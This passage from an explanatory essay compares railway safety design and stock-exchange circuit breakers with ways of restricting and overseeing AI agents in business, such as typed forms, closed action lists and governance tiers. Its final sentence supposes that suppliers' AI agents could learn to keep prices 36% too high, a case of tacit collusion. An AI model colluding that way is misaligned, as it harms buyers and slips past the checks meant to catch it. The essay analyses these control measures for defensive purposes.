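Haxthausen and colleagues proposed a more modest design that keeps the interlocking and the radio block centre. AI would help the train detect obstacles, while conventional software would keep it within its movement authority and decide when to slow down or hand over to a remote driver. They thought such freight trains, metros and trams could be certified under a newer American standard for autonomous products. They excluded high-speed passenger trains because they knew of no obstacle detection that was reliable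 above about 120 km/h. This was a thought experiment, and detection may have improved since 2022. It still suggests that railway experience supports separating the AI from the part that grants permission, and gives little support to letting machines negotiate that permission.

### Making agents more like trains

Companies can narrow the differences by restricting what their agents do. Reid and colleagues recommend typed messages, which put each fact in a named field of a fixed form. In their example, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that doesn't mention the departure airport or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the fields for airport and class would have been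 empty, and the agent would have stopped to ask.

Agents could also be restricted to a closed list of actions. The purchasing agent, for example, might be able only to request a quotation, place an order or cancel one. A single operator running all the agents could enforce both the forms and the list. Whether this is feasible depends on who controls the agents, and Reid and colleagues describe three tiers of control.

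| | Singular governance: one organisation controls every agent | Federated governance: several organisations accept shared rules | Open environment: no common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing example | The company's own purchasing and buying agents | A supplier with a standing contract | An unknown supplier found online |
| Closest railway case | A metro with its own track and trains | Trains that cross a border under ETCS | A level crossing with no barriers |
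| Typed messages | The company defines every field | The firms must agree on what each field means | Possible only if the other side adopts the form |
| Closed list of actions | Enforceable for every agent | Enforceable by each firm for its own agents, and by a shared platform for what passes through it | Enforceable only for the company's own agents |
| Common operator | The company | Perhaps a marketplace | None |

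The railway comparison is strongest under singular governance. Under federated governance, how well it holds depends on the contract or the marketplace. A shared form alone is not enough, because two firms can fill in the same "deadline" field and mean different things by it. Reid and colleagues advise a company operating in an open environment to assume that any other agent may be hostile.

A company can also misjudge which tier it is in. If it builds an ordering service for human customers and one of them sends an agent instead, the company is dealing with an agent it does not control and perhaps cannot identify.

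Many companies already choose the restricted option. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in 2026 and found that most agents dealing with outsiders had narrow tasks and strict limits. Few firms were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Some of this caution comes from risk assessors, who normally approve an activity only when somebody can list everything it involves, and nobody can do that for a general-purpose agent.

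An agent needs the form with five fixed fields only when it commits the company to something, so the same restrictions need not apply to its other work. If they did, the comparison with railways would fail, because the agent would lose the flexibility that companies buy language models for, and ordinary ordering software could do the job. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, describes this kind of arrangement, in which a safety function without AI protects equipment that AI controls. The form cannot show whether the agent chose a good pump, just as software that keeps a train within its authority cannot detect a cow on the line.

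### Circuit breakers in trading

Automated trading is a better test of the federated tier than a railway, because the parties compete. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value, and algorithmic trading was a suspected contributor. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far or too fast. These pauses give people time to find out what is happening, and do not require the competing programs to trust one another.

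Buyers' agents could cause a similar disturbance in the market for pumps. Suppose 1,000 of them always choose the cheaper of two suppliers. If one supplier cuts its price by 1%, all 1,000 order from it. It runs short and raises its price, so they all move to the other supplier, which then runs short and raises its price too. No agent has broken a rule, but neither supplier can plan its production. A marketplace could slow the cycle by delaying each order for a few minutes, or by pausing sales when too many buyers switch at once.

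Exchanges can pause trading because trades pass through them and traders have to accept their rules. Agents that contact one another directly may share no such intermediary. Reid and colleagues point out that if a failure spread across several marketplaces and registries, no single operator could halt it, and an operator that tried might not be legally protected. A pause also harms some people, such as an investor who needs to sell.

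Circuit breakers also respond only to sudden changes, so they would not trip if the two suppliers' agents learned to keep their prices 36% too high.
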